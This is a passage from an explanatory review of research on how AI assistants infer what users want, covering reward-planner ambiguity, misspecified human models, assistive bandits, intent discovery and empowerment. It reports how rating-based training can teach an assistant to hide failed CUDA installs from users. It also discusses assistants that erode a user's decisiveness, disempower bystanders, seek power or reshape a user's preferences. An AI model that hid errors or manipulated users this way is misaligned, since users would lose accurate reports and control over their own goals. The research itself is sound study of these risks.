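Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Three absurd explanations do very well on this measure:

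- The person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing whatever they in fact do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the behaviour, which every explanation has to reproduce anyway. A sensible explanation also has to separate what the person wants from the mistakes they make, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes it longer. With almost no added length, the sensible explanation can be reversed to say that the person wants the exact opposite of R and plans in exactly the wrong way. The reversed version predicts the same behaviour, but an assistant that believed it would work against the user.

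The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character long. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this, so their claims about simplicity apply only to "reasonable" languages, and nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable. But any ordinary language can express a minus sign briefly, so the problem of the reversed explanation is hard to avoid.

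An assistant has to act on the reward it infers, so when two explanations of a person's behaviour make identical predictions, it still matters which one the assistant picks. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, compares this with physics, where such a tie does no practical harm because either theory can be used to make predictions.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that developers have to add *normative assumptions* about the reward or the planner, which no observation can supply. One example is "Following a preselected button is a mistake." Another is the Boltzmann formula's assumption that the option people choose more often is the better one. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions, and a developer can try to build them in.

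### Which mistakes in the human model are harmless?

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in a model of human behaviour are harmless. They considered a learner with unlimited data about a person who behaves slightly differently from what the model assumes. An error is harmless if the learned reward always has the same optimal policies as the true reward. A stricter test requires the learned reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true one.

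A model that assumes people act optimally tolerates no errors. The Boltzmann-rational model still finds the right optimal policies if, in every situation, the person takes the best actions most often and every other action at least occasionally. It can still find them when a user wrongly undoes 10%, or even 40%, of good edits. On the stricter test, it tolerates only a wrong estimate of how noisy the person's choices are. A third standard model assumes that people balance reward against keeping their choices random, and on the same test it tolerates only a wrong estimate of how they weigh the two.

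Even the result with weaker assumptions doesn't cover many ordinary biases. The user in the bottom row of the table above accepts an unwanted restructuring 73% of the time, so anyone using the Boltzmann-rational model would conclude that the user wants it.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong *dynamics*, the probabilities of what each action leads to. In the help page example, a person who plans with γ = 0.9 behaves the same with or without the extra reward terms for opening and closing the page. With γ = 0.5, the two reward functions lead to different behaviour, so no single learned reward can be right for both. The script that sometimes crashes shows the same problem for the dynamics. Skalse and Abate point out that developers usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and it can be hard to tell from behaviour which one a person used.

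The theorem requires the optimal policies to be exactly the same. Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to similar policies, but they left the question for later work. A small error can still have a large effect. If the assistant uses γ = 0.89 instead of 0.9 and Φ is 5, each visit to the help page earns 4.5 − 0.89 × 5 = 0.05. But the person's behaviour puts no limit on the size of Φ, and if Φ is 500, each visit earns 5. A learner biased towards small rewards would avoid this problem, but that bias is another assumption that does not come from the data.

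Skalse and Abate found that their results usually change little if a developer tries to solve the problem by considering fewer candidate rewards. An exception is when only one particular step can ever earn a reward, because the discount factor then doesn't affect which policy is best. A shorter list is also more likely to leave out the true reward, like that of the user who splits functions to prepare a lecture.

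The assistant can also be wrong about which options the user had. A user who renames 30 variables by hand may enjoy the control or may not know that the editor has a rename command. According to Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper, Freedman and colleagues found that mistakes about people's options can be catastrophic.

### The short-sighted walker

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used simulated people to test the effect of different biases, because nobody knows a real person's true reward and so researchers cannot check whether an inference about it is right. The simulated people had eight kinds of irrationality, including random errors, optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control.

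In one test, a walker crosses a small icy grid. Each step goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips sideways otherwise, and falling into a hole carries a penalty of 10. A distant reward is worth 4, and an observer wants to know whether a nearer one is worth 1 or 0. A rational walker goes around the hole to the distant reward in both cases, so the observer learns nothing. A walker who looks only five steps ahead heads for the nearer reward if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0, so an observer who knows the walker is short-sighted can tell which value is correct.

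The same walker can badly mislead an observer who assumes Boltzmann-rationality. Chan and colleagues point out that a walker who looks at most four steps ahead may see only the nearer reward and go there even if the distant one is much better.

A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose the distant reward is worth 4, and the nearer one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 4. Ignoring distance and ice, a Boltzmann-rational walker would choose the nearer reward with probability σ(1 − 4) = 0.047 if it is worth 1, and 0.5 if it is worth 4. After one walk to the nearer reward, the observer's belief that it is worth 4 is

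0.5 / (0.5 + 0.047) = 0.91

After a second walk, the belief rises to 0.99. But a walker who cannot see the distant reward would go to the nearer one in both cases, so the belief should have stayed at 0.5. If the nearer reward is really worth 1, the observer would have done better to ignore the evidence.

Chan and colleagues found the same pattern in 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with 64 possible reward functions. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann-rationality often gave worse results than making no inference. When the observer knew the exact bias, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality could reveal more than rational behaviour did. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses.

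They also simulated drivers merging into traffic with four possible reward functions. In this table, an information gain of about 1.39 would mean certainty about the driver's reward, and a similarity of 1 would mean that the inferred reward has the same relative weights as the true one:

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Information gained | Similarity of inferred and true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 |
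| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 |

Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. Those who planned seven steps ahead always merged, whatever their reward, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about what they wanted.

Random errors can reveal how strongly a person prefers one option to another. A perfectly rational person always picks the better of two options, however small the difference in value. A Boltzmann-rational person sometimes picks the worse one, but less often as the difference grows, so the frequency of their choices indicates its size. This inference works only if people's errors follow the Boltzmann formula.

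An imperfect human model can still be useful. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, an observer who knew the kind of bias but not its strength often did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann-rationality. This held even when the observer mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. These results are compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem, which is about recovering exactly the right optimal policies when any reward function is possible, because Chan and colleagues measured average accuracy with a short list of candidates. But they simulated one bias at a time, while real people have a mixture, including some that researchers have not yet described.

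### When users see only part of the result

A user who chooses sensibly can still give misleading feedback if they don't know what happened. Assistants do much of their work, such as reading web pages and running commands, out of the user's sight. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) showed how training on users' ratings can then reward an assistant for hiding its mistakes.

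In one example, an assistant installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. The driver is worth 1 to the user. CUDA is worth 10 if the installation succeeds and −5 if it fails, and in this version it succeeds half the time. The assistant can also turn off error messages during the installation, which makes a failure worse by 1 because the user doesn't find out about it.

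The user sees only a log. If the log mentions the driver but not CUDA, the assistant may have stopped after the driver, for a total of 1, or may have hidden a failure, for a total of 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. A user who considers these equally likely rates the log at −2. A failure that appears in the log gets a rating of 1 − 5 = −4, so hiding it improves the rating. The averages are:

| What the assistant does | Average rating | Average true value |
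|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | −2 | 1 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 4.5 | 3 |

An assistant trained to maximise these ratings will hide errors, even without any intention to deceive, because training reinforces whatever gets the higher rating.

A more suspicious user can prevent this. With these numbers, hiding errors no longer improves the assistant's rating once the user is more than 5/6 sure that a missing message means a hidden failure. But suspicion can also cause a problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the assistant should stop after the driver. A user who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure rates stopping there at 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4. Trying to install CUDA and logging the result gets a rating of −2.5, which is also its true value. Training therefore favours an attempt that will probably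 fail, because the log shows that the assistant isn't hiding anything.

Lang and colleagues call the first problem *deceptive inflation*, in which the assistant gets better ratings and makes the user overestimate its work more. They call the second *overjustification*, in which the assistant gives up true reward and makes the user underestimate its work less. They proved that if training on ratings leads to the wrong policy, that policy must show at least one of the two. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the user. The result also covers direct preference optimisation, so doing without a separate reward model does not avoid these problems.

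A possible solution is to include the user's beliefs in the human model. Lang and colleagues tried this in four tests with a simulated user whose beliefs they knew. The ordinary method never found the best policy. The modified method found it in three tests, once by luck, but failed in the example above, where the assistant still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same message whether error messages are on or off, so the ratings cannot show which setting the user would prefer.

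In practice, a developer would also have to know what each user believes after seeing each log. Lang and colleagues suggest letting users question the assistant about what it did. They also mention combining cheap ratings based on partial information with more expensive ratings from people who see everything.

### Learning the human model and combining evidence

Developers can try to learn the human model from data instead of assuming one. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 by learning the human model and the reward in separate steps, but ran into significant practical difficulties, according to Skalse and Abate (2024). Chan and colleagues note that the approach was only slightly better than assuming Boltzmann-rationality. Shah and colleagues blamed this on their neural network, which was less reliable than exact planning.

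Researchers can avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result by learning the reward and people's mistakes separately, if they already know the reward in some tasks. In the Minecraft study, for example, the researchers had the blueprint of every house, so they could see which blocks were mistakes. But a developer still has to assume that people make the same kinds of mistakes in tasks where the goal is unknown.

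Another approach combines different kinds of feedback. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, give the example of a lottery. People who judge outcomes prefer winning to losing, while those who judge decisions may say that buying a ticket was a mistake, even if it won.

Suppose a ticket costs 1 and has a one in 1,000 chance of winning a prize worth V to the buyer. If someone would rather have a winning ticket than no ticket, V is more than 1. If they also think buying a ticket is a bad decision, V is less than 1,000. Together, the two answers place V between 1 and 1,000. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose deliberately collecting both kinds of answer, but have not yet tested this.

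### Asking about what the user left unclear

An assistant can also ask about the specific part of the reward that behaviour leaves unclear. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a robot arm that learns to carry a coffee cup across a table by watching people do it. If the cup passes a laptop at very different distances each time, the person may not care about the laptop, or may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright.

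In their human model, the probability of a path is proportional to

exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

Each φ measures a feature of the path, such as its distance from the laptop. θ is how much the person cares about that feature, and β is how attentive they are to it. Behaviour depends only on the product βθ, so a person who cares a lot but is inattentive can behave the same way as one who cares less but is more attentive. This is a simple case of the trade-off between planner and reward.

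The robot first measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. It compares this variation with simulations in which the feature did or did not matter to identify the features that the person probably neglected. A language model removes features that are unlikely to matter for the task. The robot then says what is unclear, for example "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop," and asks for more demonstrations. It learns from these on the assumption that the person was paying attention to the feature it named.

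In simulations with one neglected feature, this worked better than asking about features at random. Merker and colleagues then tested it with 12 people and a real robot arm. The robot either named the neglected feature, showed what it had learned so far, or only asked for more demonstrations. The researchers scored the result on a scale from the worst to the best available path. Naming the feature raised the average score by 0.021. The average fell by 0.016 when the robot showed what it had learned and by 0.018 when it only asked for more demonstrations.

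The gain depended on how the robot used the new demonstrations. When it treated them like any others, the score fell by 0.017, even after the robot had named the feature. When the researchers applied the special treatment to all three groups, the groups no longer differed significantly. So the question may have helped mainly by telling the robot what the person was attending to, and less by improving the demonstrations.

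The experiment also made the problem easier than it would be in practice, because the robot always named the right feature and the researchers had told participants that all four features mattered. The experiment therefore did not test whether the method can recognise someone who really doesn't care about the laptop. Participants did not find the task any easier when the robot named a feature. Five preferred having the robot name a feature, five preferred seeing the robot's behaviour, and two preferred no guidance.

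### Making people fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people answer so that the answers would fit the model the developer already uses, instead of learning a better human model.

In one study, participants compared short clips of a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost 1 point for each move, gained 1 for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching the destination. The most common model of how people make such comparisons assumes they judge clips by *partial return*, the total reward earned during each clip. Another assumes they judge clips by *regret*, how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones.

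Suppose the vehicle starts 10 moves from its destination. In clip A, it drives three moves away from the destination and collects two coins, for a partial return of −1. In clip B, it drives three moves towards the destination, for a partial return of −3. Judged by partial return, A is better. After clip A, the vehicle is 13 moves away, so its best possible total is −1 + 50 − 13 = 36. After clip B, the best possible total is −3 + 50 − 7 = 40. Clip A has a regret of 4 and clip B has a regret of 0, so B is better when judged by regret.

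Without guidance, people's answers fitted the regret model better, which is a problem for the many systems that assume partial return. The difference largely disappears for a language model that gives a single response, but it becomes important when people judge several steps of a longer task.

The researchers tried three ways of changing people's answers:

| Method | Did answers fit the intended model better? | Did the learned reward lead to better behaviour? |
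|---|---|---|
| Showing the partial return or regret of each clip | Yes, for both models | Yes, for both |
| Training people to use the model | Yes, for both | Only for regret |
| Training them in one game and testing them in another | Only for partial return | Yes, for both |
| Changing the wording of the question | Slightly, and significantly only for partial return | Yes, for both |

The first method is only a proof of concept, because calculating these numbers requires the true reward. The tests of the other methods had just nine or ten participants per group. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game left people too tired to apply the model.

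Training people to use partial return made their answers fit the model much better, but the learned reward led to worse behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to an identifiability problem with partial return. Even when people answer as the model assumes, comparisons between clips of equal length cannot show, for instance, whether each move loses a point or earns one, because switching between the two changes both clips' totals by the same amount. That difference determines whether the vehicle should finish the delivery or keep driving around.

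Changing the question is the easiest method in practice. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people slightly towards partial return. But the effect of a new wording is hard to predict. In one version of the game, tunnels sent the vehicle to random places. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to consider both the points earned and where the vehicle ended up. The clearest effect was to move people towards the regret model, which was not the model the researchers intended.

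Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. They could separate the two in their experiments because they taught participants the point values beforehand. A user who asks for a file to be cleaned up has been given no point values, so a new question could also change what they decide they want.

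## What if users do not yet know what they want?

Someone who asks an assistant to clean up a file may not know how they like their code laid out until they have worked with it. Their early requests are then experiments, and an assistant that treats them as settled preferences will learn the wrong reward. This can happen even if the user's true reward never changes, because the user is still finding out what it is.

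### Learning by trying

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, studied a very simple version of this problem. A multi-armed bandit takes its name from slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts, and has to divide the plays between finding out which machine is best and using the best one so far. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

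1. The person suggests an option, based on the results so far.
2. The assistant sees the suggestion and picks an option, which may be a different one.
3. The person sees which option the assistant picked and experiences the reward. The assistant never observes the reward.

Regret here is the total shortfall compared with picking the best option every time.

The problem is easy if the person already knows the best option and only makes random mistakes, because the assistant can pick whatever the person has suggested most often. Chan and colleagues proved a bound on the assistant's mistakes in this case. If there are two options and the person suggests the better one 73% of the time, the assistant will make at most about nine mistakes on average, however long the pair works together.

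The same assistant can do lasting damage when the person is still learning. Suppose a user can have brief or detailed comments in their code. Brief comments are always worth 0.5 to this user. Detailed ones are worth 1 in 80% of files and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.8, but the user doesn't know this yet. The first file with detailed comments happens to be bad, so the user asks for brief comments from then on and tries detailed ones again every tenth file. Without the assistant, the user would probably soon correct the mistake, since two good results would raise their observed average for detailed comments to 0.67.

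With the assistant, the user never gets those results. By the time they try detailed comments again, most of their requests have been for brief ones, so the assistant treats the request for detailed comments as a mistake and writes brief comments again. The user's only experience of detailed comments is still the bad one. They lose 0.3 per file on average for as long as they use the assistant.

Chan and colleagues proved that an assistant of this kind can fail permanently. In their proof, a person chooses between an option of known value and one of unknown value, and always suggests whichever has done best so far. If the person and the assistant both choose the known option in the same round, they will choose it in every later round. That person could also get stuck without an assistant, whereas the user in the example above gets stuck only because of the assistant.

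To avoid this, the assistant can sometimes pick each option regardless of what the person suggests, doing so less and less often but never stopping. In the other rounds, it picks the person's most frequent suggestion. Chan and colleagues proved that the pair's average regret then shrinks to zero if the person most often suggests the option with the best average so far. But this assistant will sometimes write detailed comments for a user who has clearly asked for brief ones. A real assistant could instead offer the detailed version as an alternative.

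In a variant where the assistant either acts or lets the person act, the trained assistants developed a similar approach. They first tried the options evenly so the person could learn about them, then watched what the person chose, and finally repeated the apparent favourite. Assistants trained with people who already knew their preferences skipped the first stage.

### When a worse learner is easier to help

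The assistant can also learn from a person's choices how earlier options turned out, and some ways of choosing reveal more than others. In a strategy called win-stay-lose-shift, a person keeps the same option after a good result and switches at random after a bad one. Without the assistant's help, this strategy performs poorly because the person abandons even the best option after a single bad result. With two options that succeed 80% and 50% of the time, they would spend about 29% of rounds on the worse one, however much experience they had.

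But each suggestion from this person shows whether the last result was good or bad, so the assistant can keep a full record of the results and apply the best known method for bandit problems. Chan and colleagues proved that, when every result is either good or bad, the pair can do as well as an ideal learner who experiences the rewards directly.

They tested this with four options, 50 rounds and several simulated ways of learning. A neural network learned to assist each type of simulated person. With help, win-stay-lose-shift had an average regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy. The table gives the change in total reward compared with no assistance:

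| How the simulated person chooses | Assistant has the right model of the person's learning | Assistant assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually the best option so far, sometimes a random one | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that could turn out to be very good | +2.43 | +1.28 |
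| Near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Assistance that assumed the person already knew what they wanted was worse than no help in four of the five cases. The near-optimal strategy had little room for improvement, and Chan and colleagues attribute its small loss with the right model to imperfect training.

They also proved that an assistant can do well only if the person's choices carry enough information. To pick the best of N equally likely options with an error rate of at most f, the assistant needs at least (1 − f) × log₂N − 1 bits from those choices. With 1,024 options and an error rate of 10%, that is 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 bits. In the experiments, people whose first five choices revealed more about the best option tended to have lower regret with assistance (a correlation of −0.82).

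Lawrence Chan, who began this work as the intern project described earlier, criticized it in 2026. Chan still thinks that people often learn their preferences only through experience, and considers the main result to be the proof that an assistant can block this learning. But Chan now considers the finding about informative choices, which was presented in the paper as surprising, fairly obvious. The more serious complaint is that the paper does not show how to use its insight in a real algorithm. The researchers trained a network on simulated people whose rewards and learning rules they had chosen. This avoids the hard part, because the developer of a coding assistant does not know the rewards or learning rules of its users. Each choice a real user makes also changes the situation in which they make the next.

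A later extension, *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021), simplifies part of the problem by letting the assistant see which class of reward each option produced. The assistant then only has to learn how the person values each class. Similarly, a coding assistant can see whether its edit passed the tests, even if it cannot see how much the user cares about passing them.

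### Showing options instead of asking

Clarifying questions, including those that REVOIR selects, are useful only if the user can answer them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who wants help with a personal essay and asks for "a unique tone." The assistant asks what kind of tone, but the user doesn't know. The assistant writes a very emotional draft, which feels like too much, and then a cooler one, which feels too distant. It takes several more attempts for the user to realise they want an essay that is emotionally restrained but still personally revealing.

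Kim and colleagues built a training method called DiscoverLLM around this process. Its user simulator starts from a finished piece, such as a story. A language model lists the specific requirements the piece satisfies, makes them more abstract in several stages, and arranges the results in a tree. In the tree for a poem, "includes an animal" might lead to "includes a pet", which divides into "includes a cat" and "set indoors".

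At the start of a conversation, the simulated user knows only a few abstract requirements and cannot ask for anything more specific. Requirements one level down become available when the assistant asks about them directly or produces something that satisfies them. A question such as "what type of animal?" does not help, but a poem about a dog can make the user realise that they want a pet. Near misses also add to a score, and when the score passes a random threshold, the requirement moves from undiscovered to emerging, or from emerging to discovered. The user can give only a vague hint about an emerging requirement, such as "maybe a smaller animal?"

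The reward for each response is

reward = number of newly discovered requirements − length penalty

where the penalty is at most 1. If three short sample poems reveal two requirements and have a length penalty of 0.4, the response earns 1.6. A long revision that reveals nothing can earn −1.

Kim and colleagues trained small Llama and Qwen models on 500 finished pieces from each of three areas, and tested them on 100 others in conversations of five turns. They compared these models with the originals, with versions instructed to help users discover their intent, and, for Llama, with an earlier model trained to collaborate through follow-up questions. The table gives the share of requirements discovered, leaving out those that every model found or none did:

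| Model and task | Best comparison model | Best DiscoverLLM version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, creative writing | 38.2% | 42.4% |
| Llama, technical writing | 49.1% | 49.0% |
| Llama, drawing | 45.6% | 51.6% |
| Qwen, creative writing | 39.0% | 45.2% |
| Qwen, technical writing | 41.3% | 48.2% |
| Qwen, drawing | 47.0% | 48.9% |

The best version of the method differed between tasks, so picking the best one for each task after seeing the results makes the method look slightly better than any single version. No model came close to fully satisfying the user. Even the best final pieces met less than 39% of the most specific requirements, and that figure excludes requirements that no model met.

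The instruction to help users discover their intent worked poorly with Llama, which mainly asked questions that the simulated user couldn't answer. Qwen offered concrete options instead and improved. But offering options at every turn was not ideal either, since a user sometimes has to see one idea developed before noticing what else they want. The Qwen version that discovered the most intent in creative writing sometimes offered alternatives and sometimes worked on a single draft.

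In a study with 75 people who each wrote a story, poem or essay, 84% of those using DiscoverLLM rated the interaction at least 7 out of 10, compared with 78% for the original Qwen model and 72% for the instructed one. With about 25 people per group, the difference between DiscoverLLM and the original model is one or two people. Some participants said that DiscoverLLM had anticipated what they were thinking, while others found its options overwhelming or rather standardised.

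### Is the goal already there?

In DiscoverLLM, the simulated user's whole tree exists before the first message, even though the user seems to form a goal during the conversation. θ is fixed, and only the user's knowledge of it changes. Similarly, each option in the bandit model has a fixed average reward from the start. Both models relax the assumption that users know their goal, but they still assume that each user has one fixed goal.

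Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they model the discovery of existing intents rather than the construction of new ones, and that an assistant may have more influence over what people want when they start with no direction. Their simulated users also never change their minds. For example, a user who has discovered the intent "includes a cat" cannot later decide that a horse would be better.

The order in which an assistant shows options could affect what a real person ends up wanting. Suppose someone with no animal in mind would become attached to whichever one they first saw in a good poem. They would be satisfied whether the assistant began with a cat or a horse, but would end up with different poems. The simulator can represent only one of these outcomes as the user discovering what they want. Training with the simulator therefore cannot teach an assistant to recognise when it is shaping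 a preference, or to show a wider range of options in case it is.

The user study does not settle the question for real people, because a participant may feel that an assistant "knew my needs" whether it found an existing preference or suggested an attractive new one. Researchers could tell these apart by showing similar groups different first options and checking whether their final preferences differed. Even so, the simulated tree can be useful for training. A model can learn from an artificial user to offer concrete alternatives, just as the image-generation model learned from one to ask useful questions.

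### Goals written as text

*Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the original assistance game's single fixed θ, which comes from a set that the designer chooses in advance, with a collection of goals that can grow, shrink and change. This collection is part of the state, and the reward is the number of current goals that the assistant has satisfied. A user might start with "buy cake ingredients," refine this to "buy vanilla cake ingredients for 12," and then add "don't buy dairy." Once an item is in the basket, buying it is no longer a goal.

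Their method, GOOD, keeps several possible lists of goals in plain language. After each exchange, a language model proposes new lists and removes unlikely ones. In one version, the model also compares a sample of pairs and decides which list fits the conversation better. A win adds 2 to a list's win score and a loss adds 2 to its loss score. If both lists seem likely, both win scores rise by 1, and if both seem unlikely, both loss scores do. GOOD then calculates

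score = (wins + 1) / (wins + losses + 2)

and acts on a list if this is at least 0.85 and the remaining uncertainty is low. After two clear wins and no losses, the score is 5/6, or about 0.83, so the assistant should keep talking. A third win raises it to 7/8, or 0.875, which is enough. If the list has also lost once, it needs eight wins.

This score measures how well a list does compared with the other lists, not the probability that it is correct. A mediocre list can score highly if the others are worse, and two lists can pass the threshold together. As with REVOIR, the language model also has to generate the right goal at some point.

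Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on grocery shopping and a simulated household robot, and compared it with an assistant that used the full conversation but no list of goals. In the tests that people rated, all the assistants used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. Shopping baskets had an average rating of 65% without a list of goals, 75% with pairwise comparisons, and 77% when the model picked the most likely list. For the robot, the ratings were 44%, 63% and 62%, respectively. The robot without a list of goals often kept asking questions or repeated useless actions, possibly because the model handled the long conversation poorly. The average robot task took 14 minutes with pairwise comparisons, compared with 4 minutes without a list of goals.

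Another language model played the users, following written profiles. One profile described a writer with a dairy allergy whose favourite cake was a vegan carrot cake with cashew frosting. The simulated user revealed these details gradually, but the profile stayed the same. So although the new game allows a person's goals to change, the experiments mainly tested whether the assistant could find and keep track of fixed goals.

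People can read the goals, which is a practical advantage. A user who sees "don't buy dairy" on the list could change it to "don't buy milk," which would be hard to do with the numbers inside a reward model. It is still unclear how much such corrections would help, a question Ma and colleagues leave to future work.

### Helping without inferring a goal

If a user has no clear goal, an assistant could try to give them more control instead of guessing what they want. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, trained assistants to do this by maximising the user's empowerment, which they measure by how strongly the user's actions affect what happens later:

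empowerment = average of log₂ [P(future state | user's action) / P(future state)]

This quantity is the *mutual information* between the action and the future state, which is how much knowing one reveals about the other. Suppose a user is equally likely to keep or undo an edit. If the software always obeys, the result the user chooses has a probability of 0.5 before they act and 1 afterwards, so the user has log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit of empowerment. Empowerment falls to about 0.53 bits if the software does the opposite 10% of the time, and to zero if it ignores the user.

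Myers and colleagues add up this quantity over the whole interaction, giving later steps less weight. They call the total *effective empowerment* because it uses the person's actual behaviour, whereas most earlier work used the most control that any behaviour could achieve. To estimate it, they train one neural network to predict future states from the current state and both players' actions, and another to predict them without the person's action. The difference between the two measures how much the person's action matters, and the assistant receives it as a reward.

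They also proved a connection with the person's own reward:

average reward ≥ (e / β) × √(effective empowerment)

where e is about 2.72 and β measures how reliably the person chooses better actions. A fourfold increase in empowerment therefore doubles the guaranteed minimum. The guarantee applies to an average over all the goals a person might have, and assumes that these goals are spread evenly over every possible state. It also requires a Boltzmann-rational person, a very long horizon and a world in which every state is reachable. Real goals are much less evenly spread, since few people want their files in a random state.

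In one experiment, the assistant moved blocks on a grid while a simulated person tried to reach a goal. With two blocks, the method eventually matched an earlier empowerment method, and with more blocks it did much better. The second experiment used Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated player trained to imitate people:

| Kitchen | Empowerment | Reward inference | Earlier empowerment method | Random actions |
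|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method performed best in all three kitchens, in tests that involved no real people. The assistant that tried to infer the reward was no better than random in one kitchen, barely better in another and much worse than random in the third. Beating it is therefore weak evidence against reward inference in general.

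### Finishing only what is predictable

Ellis and colleagues used a much simpler calculation for their coding assistant, which increases empowerment without inferring goals. When the next piece of code is easy to predict, typing it gives the programmer little control over the result. So the assistant should write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice.

To create training examples, the researchers cut a program at a random point and had a language model estimate the probability of the code that followed. The assistant learned to write the longest continuation whose combined probability stayed above a threshold, which was 1/16 in the version tested with people. Suppose the next ten tokens each have a probability of 0.95, for a combined probability of about 0.60. If the token after that starts a function name and has a probability of only 0.1, the combined probability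 drops to about 0.06, just below 1/16. The assistant learns to write the ten tokens and leave the name to the programmer.

The training data came from a language model's solutions to 4,138 programming problems. In tests where the same model simulated the programmer, the method raised the success rate on hard problems by an average of 192% compared with training the assistant to imitate continuations regardless of how predictable they were.

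In the user study described earlier, people accepted 8.1% of the new assistant's suggestions and 6.2% of the other's. They also deleted less of the code they accepted from the new assistant, an average of 9.6 characters per suggestion instead of 12.9. But the new assistant made about 208 suggestions per person and the other made 333, so people accepted roughly 17 suggestions from the new assistant and 21 from the other. The benefit was mainly fewer and shorter interruptions. Some of it may have come from length alone, because the new assistant's suggestions were about half as long. In the simulations, an assistant limited to very short suggestions had a similar acceptance rate with two of the models, but a lower success rate.

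Participants knew what they were trying to do. They had a programming problem with tests, and had already worked on it by themselves for 25 minutes. The study shows that an assistant can help such people without inferring their goal, but it does not show that an assistant can help people who have not yet formed a goal.

### Control over what, and for whom?

Empowerment measures how many outcomes a person can control, but not how much they matter. Control over whether a file ends with a blank line adds as much to it as control over whether the user's data survive, if the user is equally likely to choose either way. An assistant with limited time would need other information to know which kind of control to protect.

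Effective empowerment also depends on how varied the person's choices are. If the software always obeys, the measure is about 0.08 bits for a user who keeps 99% of edits and 1 bit for a user who keeps half of them, even though both have the same control over the software. An assistant that maximised this measure could increase it by making a decided user less sure, for example by offering edits that are harder to choose between.

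Myers and colleagues regard conflict with the person's own goal as perhaps the main risk. People often want things that reduce their options. Having a child limits a couple's choice of holidays, but an assistant should not discourage them from becoming parents for that reason. A user who wants to delete an old version of their code and commit to the new one is also giving up options. An assistant that always preserved options would frustrate these people, although it would help someone who was still undecided.

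It also matters who gains control. Myers and colleagues note that a developer could reverse the sign of the objective to train a system that reduces an opponent's empowerment. Ellis and colleagues warn that an assistant trained to increase its own empowerment would seek power in general, but argue that their method avoids this because it focuses on the human's empowerment.

An assistant meant to help its user can still harm other people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) tested assistants in 110 computer-generated grid layouts that contained a user and a bystander. In 106 of them, an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's. An assistant could do this by moving an obstacle out of the user's way and into the bystander's.

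The researchers then trained the assistant to maximise the sum of the two people's empowerment. This increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and had no significant effect in the rest. But maximising the sum still allows one person to gain at the other's expense. If the user has 3 bits of empowerment and the bystander has 1, an action that changes these to 4.2 and 0 raises the total from 4 to 4.2, even though the bystander loses all control. The assistant must also know which actions each bystander can take, which may be unrealistic when there are many bystanders.

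## What if preferences change, or the assistant changes them?

Someone learning to program asks a coding assistant to explain every edit and never to write a whole function for them. Two months and several hundred accepted edits later, the same person asks it to skip the explanations and just write the code. They may have learned enough that they no longer need the explanations, or the assistant may have made them dependent on its help. The standard assistance game cannot represent either possibility, because it keeps the user's preferences, θ, fixed.

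Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption that preferences are static in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their opening example, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later asks it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that calming her worries works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would then be content with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

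### A user who can change

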